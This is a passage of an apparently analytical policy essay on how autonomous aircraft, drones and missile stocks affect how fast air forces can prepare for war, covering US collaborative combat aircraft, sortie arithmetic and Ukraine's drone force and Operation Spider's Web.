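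In October 1973, Israel's air force could have struck within hours, while its army still had to call up reservists. A lack of pilots did not hold Israel back.

Germany and Japan attacked first despite thin reserves of pilots. Their leaders expected short wars, so a shortage that would begin two or three years later did not deter them. A limit on replacing pilots restrains a government only if it expects the war to last long enough for the limit to matter. The limit may even encourage a surprise attack, because a government that knows it would lose a long war has a reason to try to win quickly.

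If software removed this limit, such a government would no longer need a quick victory and could wait in a crisis. By Jervis's reasoning, though, it would also have less to fear from a long war. Uncrewed aircraft would break the German cycle. When one is shot down, no pilot is lost and the same people can field its replacement, as Penney told reporters in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Mitchell Paper Urges USAF to Involve Operators Early*.

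The opposing argument is that crews also limit the first days of a war, because pilots need rest and aircraft do not. Take the squadron of 24 aircraft and 30 pilots. Suppose six pilots are busy planning and supervising, and the other 24 can each fly twice a day. The crews can then fly 48 sorties. If each working aircraft can fly four times a day, the gain from software depends on how many aircraft work:

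- At the American availability rate of 2024, 13 aircraft are fit to fly and could make 52 sorties. Software pilots would add only 8 percent.
- At Israel's 1967 rate of 96 percent, 23 aircraft could make 92 sorties, almost twice what the crews can manage.

Automation would strengthen an opening attack most for an air force with excellent maintenance and nearby targets, because crews are less likely to be the limit over long distances, where each aircraft flies fewer missions. Commanders can also put staff officers in cockpits and cut rest for a few days, so fatigue is a bigger problem in the second week than on the first day.

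Lack of practice could matter more in the first days than lack of pilots. If Venable's estimate is right, each pilot in a typical squadron would need eight more flights to reach the monthly minimum. That is 240 flights for the squadron, or about nine days of flying if 13 aircraft each fly twice a day. A government could send its pilots to war without this practice, but it would lose more of them. If it had them practice first, its rivals would probably notice fighter squadrons suddenly flying many times more than usual. Autonomous aircraft would not need this practice, so their owner could prepare for an attack about nine days faster and without that warning.

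## Collaborative combat aircraft: US Air Force plans for pilotless wingmen

The US Air Force is already buying aircraft that should need very little practice flying. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, these collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) will attack targets, scout and jam enemy electronics with minimal direction from the pilots of accompanying fighters, such as the F-35 and the planned F-47. Stassis (2026) writes in *Vengeance and Fury* that the Air Force expects CCAs to fly many of the missions that crewed fighters fly now.

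In March 2023 the Air Force planned to buy 1,000 CCAs, two for each of 500 crewed fighters, according to *AFA 2024* (Rosenberg, 2024). Air Force and industry leaders have since said that a pilot can manage up to six. The number of pilots still limits the size of the force, but 100 pilots with two CCAs each make a force of 300 aircraft, counting the crewed fighters, and with six each a force of 700.

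On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies whose prototypes it had been testing. General Atomics will build the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril the FQ-44 Fury, at least 150 aircraft in total by the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the purchase of fighters, said the price was classified but no more than a third of an F-35's, or roughly $30 million. Critics cited by Asia Times point out that the original target was $3 million and accuse the Air Force of "gold-plating". At $30 million, a CCA costs less to lose than a crewed fighter, but it is hardly the disposable weapon Altmann and Sauer had in mind.

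The planned number of CCAs has grown quickly. The Air Force first considered having 100 by 2029, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In September 2026, Secretary of the Air Force Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 in service by 2032. The service also wants 500 new drones to replace its remotely piloted MQ-9s, Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. It still intends to have about 1,000 CCAs eventually.

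To grow from 150 CCAs at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032, the Air Force would need about ten deliveries a month. At that rate, factories could replace 40 lost aircraft in four months, with no new pilots to train. Funding does not yet support that rate. GovCon Wire's *GA-ASI, Anduril Awarded Air Force CCA Production Contracts* reports a fiscal 2027 request of close to $1 billion, which would buy about 33 aircraft at $30 million each.

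The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the software that flies their missions. Six companies may compete to supply the software, and the service plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027. Every supplier must follow a government-owned design standard so that any company's software can run on any of the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. The Air Force can buy a licence from any of the six at any time in the next six years. It could therefore improve its whole fleet in ways that satellites would not see.

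Increment 2, a second group of designs, is at an earlier stage. Tirpak (2025) reported in *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* that Meink was leaning towards cheaper, less sophisticated designs in November 2025. According to Novelly (2026) in *Up to six designs could move ahead*, up to six designs could go forward, and the Air Force may finish refining the concepts by May 2027. Other governments are also interested. Air Combat Command announced that the Netherlands agreed in April 2026 to acquire prototype CCAs.

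### The readiness unit at Beale

In May 2025 the Air Force chose Beale Air Force Base in California as the preferred home for a new Aircraft Readiness Unit. Its mission is to provide CCAs "ready to deploy worldwide at a moment's notice", according to DVIDS's *Department of the Air Force Begins Ground Testing for Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, an official announcement. Because software does not need daily practice, the unit will fly the aircraft very little and so will need far fewer people than other units.

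According to a spokesperson in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New CCA Unit at Beale Won't Be 'Schoolhouse'*, the unit will not teach fighter pilots to work with CCAs and will need about a tenth of the staff of a traditional fighter or drone unit. A unit that would otherwise employ 300 people might manage with 30, and adding aircraft will not require a proportional increase in staff.

This plan comes closest of any American plan to generating forces without a build-up. The CCAs at Beale would do most of their preparation in peacetime, so in principle the Air Force could have them ready as soon as the order came.

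The unit would also give little warning before a war. With no practice flights to catch up on, it would look much the same the day before as on any other day. Citing operational security, the spokesperson would not say when the unit would start work or whether its aircraft would fly to forward bases or travel in crates.

Beale is a long way from any likely war, however. The first CCAs will have a combat radius of more than 700 miles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Reveals Range and Inventory Goals for F-47, CCAs*, meaning they can fly that far, fight and return. Their one-way range might be about 1,500 miles, but Hawaii is roughly 2,400 miles from California. To fight in Asia they would need to refuel on the way or be carried on transport aircraft. A rival that had not noticed the CCAs were ready would still have a fair chance of seeing them move.

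The Air Force could avoid the journey from Beale by basing CCAs near a possible enemy in peacetime. They would then be ready within hours, but easier to attack because they would be within range of the enemy's missiles.

A government can also wait more easily when its units cost little to keep ready. Israel could not afford to wait long in 1967. If the Air Force can hold its CCAs ready for a year as cheaply as for a week, the United States can negotiate at length without losing readiness.

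Thirty people may be enough to look after aircraft that seldom fly, but probably not to refuel, rearm and repair them several times a day in a war. Unless mechanics from other units join them, the CCAs would be strong in the first wave and weaker in later ones. This would favour a government planning a short, sudden attack over one expecting to defend itself for months.

All of this depends on a plan the Air Force announced before either model had flown. Nobody has yet shown that a jet can sit almost unused for months and then perform reliably in war. Idle aircraft develop faults that mechanics may not find until the next attempted flight.

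### What limits the number of sorties

An air force can fly only as many sorties a day as its most limited resource allows, whether that is aircraft, crews, maintainers, munitions or bases.

| Limit | Assumption | Sorties a day |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 60 of the 100 are fit to fly, three times a day each | 180 |
| Crews | 80 pilots, each flying 1.5 times a day | 120 |
| Maintainers | 25 teams, each preparing six aircraft a day | 150 |
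| Munitions | 2,800 missiles, two per sortie, to last ten days | 140 |
| Base | Runway, fuel and parking | 200 |

The base can fly 120 sorties a day, the most its pilots can manage. If software replaced every pilot, the missile supply, rationed to last ten days, would limit the base to 140 a day, a gain of 17 percent. If the commander ignored the ration, the base could fly 150 a day, the most its maintainers can support. That would be a gain of 25 percent, but the missiles would run out after about nine days, compared with almost twelve at the piloted rate.

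To fly all 180 sorties its aircraft allow, the base would need five more maintenance teams and 800 more missiles for the same ten days. An air force that buys software without adding maintenance teams and missiles gets much less than it expected.

Maintenance limits the first wave less, because the base can prepare those aircraft in advance. Suppose the base also receives 100 CCAs, of which 90 are fit to fly, but no more maintainers. Its first wave grows from 60 aircraft to 150, two and a half times as many. From the second day, its 25 maintenance teams limit it to 150 sorties a day, only a quarter more than the 120 it could fly without the CCAs.

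This is the main reason to worry about units like the one at Beale, but the result depends on my assumption that the CCAs arrive without maintainers. Recruiting mechanics along with the aircraft would strengthen later waves as well. Aircraft that needed less repair, which is one of the Air Force's aims for the CCA, would do the same. Either change would favour a defender that had to keep fighting after a surprise attack.

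Maintenance is already a problem for the crewed fleet. In February 2026 the head of Air Combat Command said spare parts would be his first priority if the budget grew, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aircraft Readiness Unit* page. The American availability rate in 2024 was below the 60 percent in the example. With so many aircraft waiting for repair, software pilots would have fewer to fly.

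### Missiles after the war with Iran

In 2026 the United States fought a 39-day air campaign against Iran and used up a large share of its best missiles. Mark Cancian and Chris Park of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in May how long replacing them would take. The table takes its dates from CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* and its shares from CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*.

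| Missile | Purpose | Share of stock fired | Back to the prewar level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | Long-range attack, mostly from ships | About a third | Late 2030 |
| THAAD | Defence against ballistic missiles | About half | End of 2029 |
| Patriot | Defence against aircraft and missiles | About half | Three years or more |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Defence, from ships | About a third | Early 2029 |
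| JASSM | Long-range attack, from aircraft | About a third | Several months to a year |
| PrSM | Long-range attack, from ground launchers | About half | A few months |

The United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk missiles, and recent production has been below 200 a year, so replacing them at that rate would take over five years. The Navy has asked for 785 more, but the first will not arrive until March 2030, after 34 months of production. The two CSIS researchers write that the immediate problem is time rather than money.

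The causes of the delay go back to the early 1990s, when the Pentagon told its suppliers to merge or find other business. The number of large aerospace and defence contractors fell from 51 to 5, and those that remained arranged their factories for steady peacetime production and regarded spare capacity as waste. When the Pentagon wanted to raise output in 2022, the contractors had very little spare capacity.

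CCAs will not fire most of the missiles in the table. General Atomics has tested the FQ-42 with the AIM-120, an air-to-air missile. Its maker, Raytheon, agreed in February 2026 to raise production to at least 1,900 a year, up from a goal of 1,200 set in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If each CCA carries two, arming 500 of them once takes 1,000 missiles, more than six months of production at the new rate. If all 500 fired both missiles every day, they would use a year's production in two days. The United States has stocks from earlier years, but the same factories must also supply its crewed fighters and its allies.

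Much like the shortage of pilots in Germany and Japan, a shortage of missiles hardly affects the first day of a war but gives a government a reason to try to win quickly. Automation would remove the pressure caused by a pilot shortage but not the pressure caused by a missile shortage.

Low interceptor stocks also increase what an enemy could gain by striking first. Patriot and THAAD interceptors protect air bases, and the United States has fired about half of its stock of each. Until it replaces them, aircraft parked at its bases will be easier to destroy. Cancian and Park call this a window of vulnerability for a war in the Western Pacific. A rival that expected the window to close around 2030 would have a preventive, rather than preemptive, motive to act before then. They add that China may be deterred in the meantime because it has seen how well American forces fight and has no recent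 combat experience of its own.

In an update of 10 November 2026, as President Trump considered resuming the war, Park (2026) judged in *Munition Inventories* that some munition stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short.

Cheaper missiles may loosen this limit sooner than the table suggests. CSIS's *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?* describes a programme under which the Air Force would request more than 27,000 low-cost cruise missiles for aircraft over five years, with 1,000 in 2027 and more than 5,000 in 2028. Under another programme, a ground-launched missile was agreed on in May 2026, and the first 1,000 are expected in 2027. The older, more complex weapons take 25 to 51 months to make.

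Jerry McGinn and A.J. Dilts warn in their study that Congress must still approve funds for the agreements with companies. The new firms also have yet to build on this scale. But if the plans succeed, the United States could have thousands of cheap missiles and hundreds of CCAs at about the same time, around 2030. Munitions would then no longer be the obvious limit on an opening attack, and maintainers and bases would matter more.

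### How a shorter build-up changes a head start

Suppose two equal air forces each prepare at a steady pace, and one starts a few days before the other. The first one's lead, as a share of the full force, is its head start divided by the time a full build-up takes, up to a maximum of 100 percent.

| Time to build up | Head start | Largest lead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 3 days | 20 percent of the force |
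| 5 days | 3 days | 60 percent |
| 2 days | 2 days | The whole force |
| None | None possible | None, but the parked force is a target |

In the first row, the side that starts late trails its rival by a fifth of the full force until the rival finishes preparing, and catches up three days later. The armies of 1914, which took about two weeks to mobilize, were in a similar position. In the third row, one side has prepared everything before the other has prepared anything. This lead is five times as large but disappears two days later, so a government that wanted to use it would have to decide almost at once.

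Better warning could offset the faster build-up. The slower side would have to notice and respond within about ten hours to keep the lead down to 20 percent when preparation takes two days. Satellites and other sensors may detect the first signs in that time, but governments also have to interpret them, consult allies and give orders. In October 1973 Israel had about ten hours' warning, and more than four of them passed before its leaders met to discuss the call-up.

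A real air force would mix crewed and uncrewed aircraft. Suppose a third of each side's force consists of CCAs that take two days to get ready, and the rest consists of crewed fighters that take 15. A side with a two-day head start would have all of its CCAs ready but only 13 percent of its fighters, a lead of about 42 percent of its total force. Without CCAs, the same head start would give a lead of 13 percent. A modest number of aircraft that can be readied quickly can therefore account for most of the lead.

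The last row describes two forces that are always ready, as the Air Force wants its CCAs to be. Van Evera's first-mobilization advantage disappears because neither side has anything left to mobilize. Military preparations no longer force diplomats to hurry, and nobody has to interpret a rival's call-up. Van Evera's first-strike advantage remains, and its size depends on how many aircraft an attacker can destroy on the ground.

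Suppose two air forces each have 100 aircraft that are permanently ready. If a surprise attack destroys 40 on one side and the survivors then fight it out, Lanchester's square law predicts that the attacker wins with 80 aircraft left. If the defender has spread out its aircraft so that the attack destroys only ten, the attacker still wins but has 44 left. A government might well decide that winning a war is not worth losing more than half its force.

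CCAs may be hard to spread across many bases. The first models need a runway, so they depend on the same kind of airfield as fighters, although the Air Force has considered launching the second group from other aircraft. A modelling study from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, reported by Asia Times, places 500 CCAs at dispersed bases in Japan and the Philippines. Each extra base needs its own fuel, missiles and mechanics, so dispersal offsets some of the savings in staff.

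For some years, one side may always be ready while the other still needs two weeks to prepare. The ready side could attack at any time with its whole force. It would also have less reason to hurry, since it could watch a rival mobilize for days and still be prepared first, as Falkenhayn argued for Germany in 1914. The slower side would have to strike early, stay on alert at great expense, or accept that it will always start behind.

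### Can software copy a fighter pilot's skill?

All these calculations assume that an aircraft without a pilot is worth roughly as much in battle as one with a pilot. Four US Air Force officers deny this. Browne, Harp and colleagues, in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), describe a hope that autonomy will reduce the long and costly training of pilots to "a copy-and-paste operation". They have flown stealth fighters and remotely piloted aircraft themselves, and they think the hope is unrealistic in the near term for three reasons:

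1. **Perception.** A pilot's displays may show friends as enemies, or aircraft where there are none, and the pilot has to work out which information to trust. Software has usually been spared this. In the AlphaDogfight trials of 2020, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator, but it always knew exactly where its opponent was.
2. **Data.** Software learns from examples, and there are few from modern air combat. The last two times an American aircraft shot down a crewed fighter were in 1999 and 2017. Nor can planners know before a war what a clever enemy will do. Browne and colleagues cite a cancer-detection program whose accuracy fell from 93 to 70 percent when researchers moved it to a different hospital.
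3. **Adversarial attack.** An opponent can look for inputs that fool the software. In one experiment, small changes to radar images made a program misidentify military vehicles up to 64 percent of the time. Amateur players beat a "superhuman" program for the board game Go in more than 97 percent of games by using a strategy it could not handle.

Browne and colleagues also found that the Air Force had exaggerated an AI's role in flying the X-62, an experimental F-16. In 2024 the service announced that nobody had touched the controls throughout a flight with its Secretary, Frank Kendall, on board. The researchers found that the AI had flown only limited parts of the flight, while the opposing aircraft constantly sent the AI its position. The Air Force corrected its press release when the researchers asked about it.

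Browne and colleagues' comparison with self-driving cars is now outdated. They argued that companies had spent more than $100 billion without successfully deploying fully autonomous vehicles. Waymo's driverless cars now give more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in November 2026 in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. But the same month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that worries Browne and colleagues. Roads also have no enemy trying to confuse the cars, so success there is only weak evidence about air combat.

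A CCA does not need all of a fighter pilot's skill, because a human can find and choose the target while the CCA carries extra missiles, moves a sensor closer or draws enemy fire. By late 2024 the Air Force had adopted a similar division of labour. Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said CCAs would stay under tight control, within direct radio contact of a crewed aircraft, and return to base if they lost contact.

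Browne and colleagues call this arrangement tethering and regard it as a step backward. Autonomous aircraft were meant to keep fighting when the enemy jams communications, but tethered ones would return to base. Pilots would also have to supervise unreliable machines during battle. The enemy would know to target the fighters, because destroying one that controls six CCAs could take seven aircraft out of the fight.

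If a first strike on an air base destroyed ten fighters, up to 60 CCAs at other bases might have nobody to direct them, unless other pilots could take them over. A force that looks dispersed might still depend on a few crewed aircraft parked close together. Quick handover of control between pilots would therefore make a tethered force safer from surprise attack, as well as more useful in battle.

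If Browne and colleagues are right, fast force generation would still give a large, well-hidden lead, but the lead would be less useful than it seemed, so a rational government would have little reason to use it. The danger would come from a government that believed its own public claims. Browne and colleagues write that technical experts in the Air Force privately recognize limits that its public statements leave out, so the people who decide on war might not hear of them.

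### What the flight tests have shown

Flight tests since their article answer part of the criticism. The YFQ-42A, the Vengeance prototype, began flying in August 2025, according to the U.S. Air Force. In September 2026 CCAs were flying with crewed fighters, but Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, noted that trials of real teamwork were still to come. Exercise Emerald Flag, which followed in December, was to be the first large-scale test of that teamwork.

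At the start of December, a YFQ-42A also became the first CCA to launch an air-to-air missile from an internal weapons bay, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). It fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert at a target that existed only as data. The test showed that the aircraft could carry and release the missile, but not whether its sensors would have found a real enemy that was trying to hide, which is the problem Browne and colleagues put first.

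Software has already chosen targets in war, as in the Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, but the fuel canisters targeted there were much easier to find than a fighter that is manoeuvring and jamming. The evidence so far therefore suggests that a CCA can take off, fly in formation and fire when a pilot tells it to, but not yet that it could replace the pilot.

In April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed in California shortly after take-off, and test flights of that model stopped for about six weeks until it had a software fix. The fix could then be copied to every aircraft of the type at once, whereas a lesson from a crewed accident has to reach each pilot separately. But the fault had also grounded every aircraft of the type. An air force that relied on one program could find its whole uncrewed fleet grounded when it was needed. Having two airframes and several software suppliers reduces this risk.

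The same is true of weaknesses that an enemy finds. A trick that fools one CCA will probably fool all CCAs running the same software, until their owner learns of the trick and corrects the program. A state that had secretly found such a weakness might lose its advantage with the next update, so it would have a reason to use it soon. Browne and colleagues present adversarial attack as a reason to doubt that CCAs will work, but in a crisis it could also give an opponent a reason to strike first.

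## Ukraine since 2022: drone crews and the strike on Russian air bases

The US Air Force hopes to multiply its aircraft without training many more pilots, whereas Ukraine has done so by quickly training pilots for a much simpler machine. Matlack and Gill (2026), who studied Ukrainian drone training for the London School of Economics, write that Ukraine's drone output has grown from almost nothing in 2022 to an expected seven million in 2026. In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky gave a higher figure of ten million a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*, 2026).

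### Training a drone pilot

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives. Its pilot steers it by remote control while wearing goggles that show live video from its camera. According to the Irish Times (2025), a simple FPV drone costs a few hundred euros and can fly about 20 kilometres, and analysts think these drones cause about three-quarters of all casualties in eastern Ukraine.

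The basic course at Kyiv's Killhouse Academy lasts at least six days and costs a civilian about €165. RBC-Ukraine's *Від симулятора до фронту* (*From the simulator to the front*, 2026) reports that a recruit can learn to fly within days but trains for two to six weeks before combat. Major Yurii Fedorenko, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, says preparing for combat takes four months. Even four months is a small fraction of the years a fighter pilot needs.

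Experience still matters after the course. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Why Drone Producers Should Invest in Training Operators*, writes that experienced Ukrainian pilots routinely fly FPV missions at 15 to 25 kilometres, while a novice may struggle to fly the same drone a few kilometres. Matlack and Gill cite an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability account for up to 80 percent of a mission's success. That share seems hard to measure, but the difference in range is large enough to show that experience matters a great deal.

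Ukraine built its drone training system in about two years. Groups of instructors founded the first drone schools in early 2024, according to Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many 'Ace' Drone Pilots From?*, and by spring 2026 most new pilots went through one before joining a unit. Civilians can sign a contract that guarantees them service as a drone operator. The army created new specialist jobs for drone operators and a separate service branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, which the Australian Army Research Centre calls the first of its kind. Stanovych reported in *Second drone brigade in two months* (September 2026) that Ukraine was recruiting for its 446th Unmanned Systems Brigade, soon after forming the 445th.

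### What limits the drone force

Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, reports that by October the ministry's purchasing agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Deliveries therefore rose by about 270 percent, not the 370 percent in the title, and the figure measures government purchases rather than factory output. Foreign money explains part of the increase, including €1.2 billion that the European Union paid Ukraine for drones and missiles in October.

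Russia also makes millions of drones a year, according to the Irish Times. The best recent figures are for its long-range Shahed-type drones, which fly hundreds of kilometres and explode on their target. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Russian state company Rosatom about a planned carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan. The plant could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise output by 78 percent by 2029. These figures imply a current output of about 36,000 a year and suggest that production depends heavily on the supply of carbon fibre.

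Pilots may be scarcer than small drones. Using ten million drones a year, or about 27,000 a day, would take some 5,500 crews each launching five a day, every day of the year. Ukraine trained more than 5,000 operators in 2025, according to the defence ministry figure in Militarnyi's *More than 5,000 UAV Operators Trained for Ukrainian Defense Forces*. Others learned in their units, and reconnaissance drones can fly many times, so the shortage may be smaller than this estimate. But the Irish Times also found that both sides need more people to fly their drones.

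If one operator could control three drones, 1,800 crews could do the work of 5,500. Powers writes that Britain has signed an agreement with Ukraine to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms. According to Kryzhanivska, people still fly most missions, and this is changing only gradually.

### Jamming and software

A jammer can drown out the radio link between pilot and drone with noise on the same frequency. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, describes how operators respond by changing frequencies and exploiting brief gaps in the jamming. Some drones avoid the problem by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries the signal. Both sides also use larger drones as "motherships" that carry FPV drones closer to the target.

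Software helps most at the end of a flight, when the drone is low, close to the enemy's jammers and likely to lose its signal. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target on the screen and the software steers the drone the rest of the way without further commands. Federico Borsari of the think tank CEPA writes that Ukraine has already built this into several types of short-range drone. Other software compares the camera's view with a stored map so a drone can navigate when jammers block GPS.

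Terminal guidance lets drones complete missions that jamming would have stopped, but each drone still needs a pilot to find the target. It should therefore make crews more effective without reducing the number of crews an army needs. It may also shorten training, since the final dive at a moving vehicle is among the hardest things for a novice to learn.

### Has the drone helped attackers or defenders?

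Near the front, drones have made it very dangerous to move. If each FPV drone had a one-in-five chance of stopping an armoured vehicle, a vehicle that met ten of them on its way forward would have an 11 percent chance of getting through. Ten drones cost the defender only a few thousand euros. An attacker also has to cross open ground, while a defender can stay under cover. By Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, the attacker would need to spend far more than the defender to take the ground.

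The share of casualties that drones cause is weaker evidence of a defensive advantage than it seems, because both armies attack and both use drones. An attacker can also use them to kill defenders in their trenches and cut off their supplies. The figure shows that drones are deadly, but the argument that they favour the defender depends on the attacker having to move.

Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who builds small autonomous drones, extends this case to long-range strikes. In *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, Weaver (2025) argues that autonomous drones favour territorial defence. Destroying an enemy's bombers and supply depots does not capture territory, but it can stop the enemy from capturing any. On this view, cheap strikes far behind the front help a country like Ukraine more than they help an invader.

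Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations writes in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare* that almost any state or militant group can now afford precision strikes. Cheap drones also let Russia bombard Ukrainian cities on a scale that missiles alone would not allow. On the night of 31 May 2025, Russia launched 472 drones, a record at the time.

Defenders have adapted to these raids. Borsari's Ukrainian military contacts told him in 2025 that their own large, slow, long-range drones were becoming less effective as Russian air defences improved. Ukraine now shoots down Russian Gerans, the Russian version of the Shahed, with small interceptor drones. The Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that pays for some of them, says each costs less than $2,000, probably far less than the drone it destroys. The US Army's Coyote interceptor, by comparison, cost $130,000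 in 2025, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?*

Weaver and Horowitz partly address different questions. Weaver asks whether drones help a state take territory, while Horowitz asks how cheaply it can destroy things. As in Jervis's example of 1939, ground troops in Ukraine are better off holding their positions, while parked aircraft are easy to destroy. A first strike on air bases could therefore be tempting even where an invasion would fail.

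Fast force generation has not given either side a decisive lead in this war. Russia and Ukraine each increased drone production and crew training as the other did, and each could see what the other was doing because they were already fighting. A crisis before a war would be different if one side had built up its drones and crews and the other had not yet begun.

### Eighteen months of preparation

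On 1 June 2025, in an operation called Spider's Web (often written Spiderweb in English), Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small drones launched from trucks. Because the drones took off inside Russia, close to their targets, they avoided the air defences that were stopping Ukraine's larger drones.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) spent 18 months preparing the attack. The SSU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis* gives the account of the agency's head, Vasyl Maliuk. Agents set up a haulage company in Chelyabinsk, in an office near the local branch of the FSB, Russia's security service. They bought five trucks and hired Russian drivers, who carried ordinary cargo to make the company look genuine. Meanwhile, the SSU smuggled in 150 drones and the parts for wooden cabins to hide them in.

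Maliuk's staff did not know when the order would come, so each cabin had batteries and solar panels to keep its drones charged, even at −40°C. Sanctions on Russia made the batteries difficult to import. The agents left Russia before the drivers set out for the airfields, and the drivers did not know what they were carrying.

CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar, describes the attack. The drivers parked at petrol stations and lay-bys near the bases at assigned times. Operators opened the cabin roofs by remote control and launched 117 drones, and the trucks then self-destructed. The drones hit four bases, including Belaya in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The Russian defence ministry also reported an attack in the Amur region, near the Chinese border, but nobody has confirmed damage there.

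Production speed had almost nothing to do with the result. At Zelensky's 2026 rate, Ukraine's factories make 150 drones in about eight minutes. Bondar puts the price at $600 to $1,000 each, so 150 cost at most $150,000. The scarce resources were the 18 months, the agents and the secrecy. Ukraine gained its advantage by hiding a small force for a long time, whereas a state that relied on fast mobilization would hide a large force for only a few days.

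### How automated was it?

The drones sent video and received commands over Russia's mobile phone network. They ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that keeps a drone stable and flies it to points chosen in advance, even when the signal is slow or drops out. The SSU said in a statement that some drones lost their signal, switched to a planned route "using AI" and armed their warheads automatically when they reached a target.

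Analysts disagree about how autonomous the drones were in the strike on Russian air bases. Within days, Masao Dahlgren and Lachlan MacKenzie wrote in a CSIS article on Russian bombers that the drones had found and struck targets on their own. Bondar thinks that software trained on the Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian aviation museum probably helped the operators aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but notes that nobody has confirmed it. Borsari agrees that there is no direct evidence.

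Weaver argues from the footage that the drones were not fully autonomous. They fly at about 10 metres per second, although their frames are capable of 40, and one lands gently on a wing, as he would expect from a person flying by hand over a slow connection. Autonomous drones would also have had no reason to take off one after another, and could have arrived 20 at a time, before the guards could react. It therefore seems that the autopilot flew the drones to the airfield and people flew the last part.

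The number of skilled operators may have limited the size of the attack. The SSU gathered its best operators at a single control point. Weaver estimates that the electronics for full autonomy would cost about $200 per drone. Autonomy would also make fixed-wing drones practical. They are harder for people to fly but use much less energy, so attackers could launch them from perhaps 50 kilometres away. An attacker could then enlarge a strike without finding more expert pilots, and the defender would have to search a far larger area.

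### What Ukraine destroyed

The SSU said it had hit 41 aircraft worth more than $7 billion, a third of Russia's strategic bomber force. Other counts are lower. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2025) reported a senior NATO official's estimate, and bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb destroyed fewer Russian bombers than claimed* reported an estimate from two American officials. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* and Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, relied on satellite images and video.

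| Source of the count | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SSU | 41 | Most of the 41 |
| NATO official (Novaya Gazeta Europe) | 40 | 10 to 13 |
| US officials (bne IntelliNews) | About 20 | 10 or 11 |
| The Insider | Up to 23, from drone footage | 15, from satellite images |
| Liang | No figure | 12 |

Liang's twelve are seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 transport. A year later, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gave the same counts as Liang for both bomber types. The lower counts are more convincing for aircraft destroyed, because a burnt-out bomber is easy to see from space. They could miss damage that left an aircraft looking intact, so the number hit is less certain. The SSU's list of aircraft hit also includes transports, tankers and radar aircraft, so the 41 were not all bombers.

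The share of the bomber force that Ukraine destroyed depends on whether one counts every bomber or only those able to fly. Dahlgren and MacKenzie put the whole force at 126 aircraft, so the eleven bombers lost were about 9 percent of it. But many bombers are under repair at any time. If only half of the 126 could fly and all eleven were among them, the loss was 17 percent. Fabian Hoffmann, in Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, thinks Ukraine probably hit the most usable part of the fleet, because some of the bombers were fuelled when the drones struck, as the Arab aircraft were in 1967.

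Russia cannot order replacements from abroad, as Egypt did after 1967, and it no longer makes either of the bomber types it lost. Maxim Starchak, an expert on Russian nuclear policy, estimates that replacing the seven Tu-95s will take at least seven years, because Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year (Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*). Factory output limits how fast Russia can replace the bombers, so more pilots, human or software, would not help.

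The strike had a limited military effect. United24 Media's *How Operation Spiderweb Forced Russia to Shift From Bombers to Ground-Launched Missiles* reports, citing Ukrainian sources, that by November 2025 Russia relied less on bombers and more on ground launchers for its missile attacks. The strike came just before a second round of peace talks, and Borsari notes that Russia's position in them did not change.

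### Why the bombers stood in the open

Starchak explains that Russia had already tried to disperse its bombers. For years it kept them mainly at Engels and Ukrainka. After Ukrainian drones repeatedly struck Engels, commanders moved some to Belaya and Olenya. All the aircraft that Liang counts as destroyed were at Belaya and Olenya.

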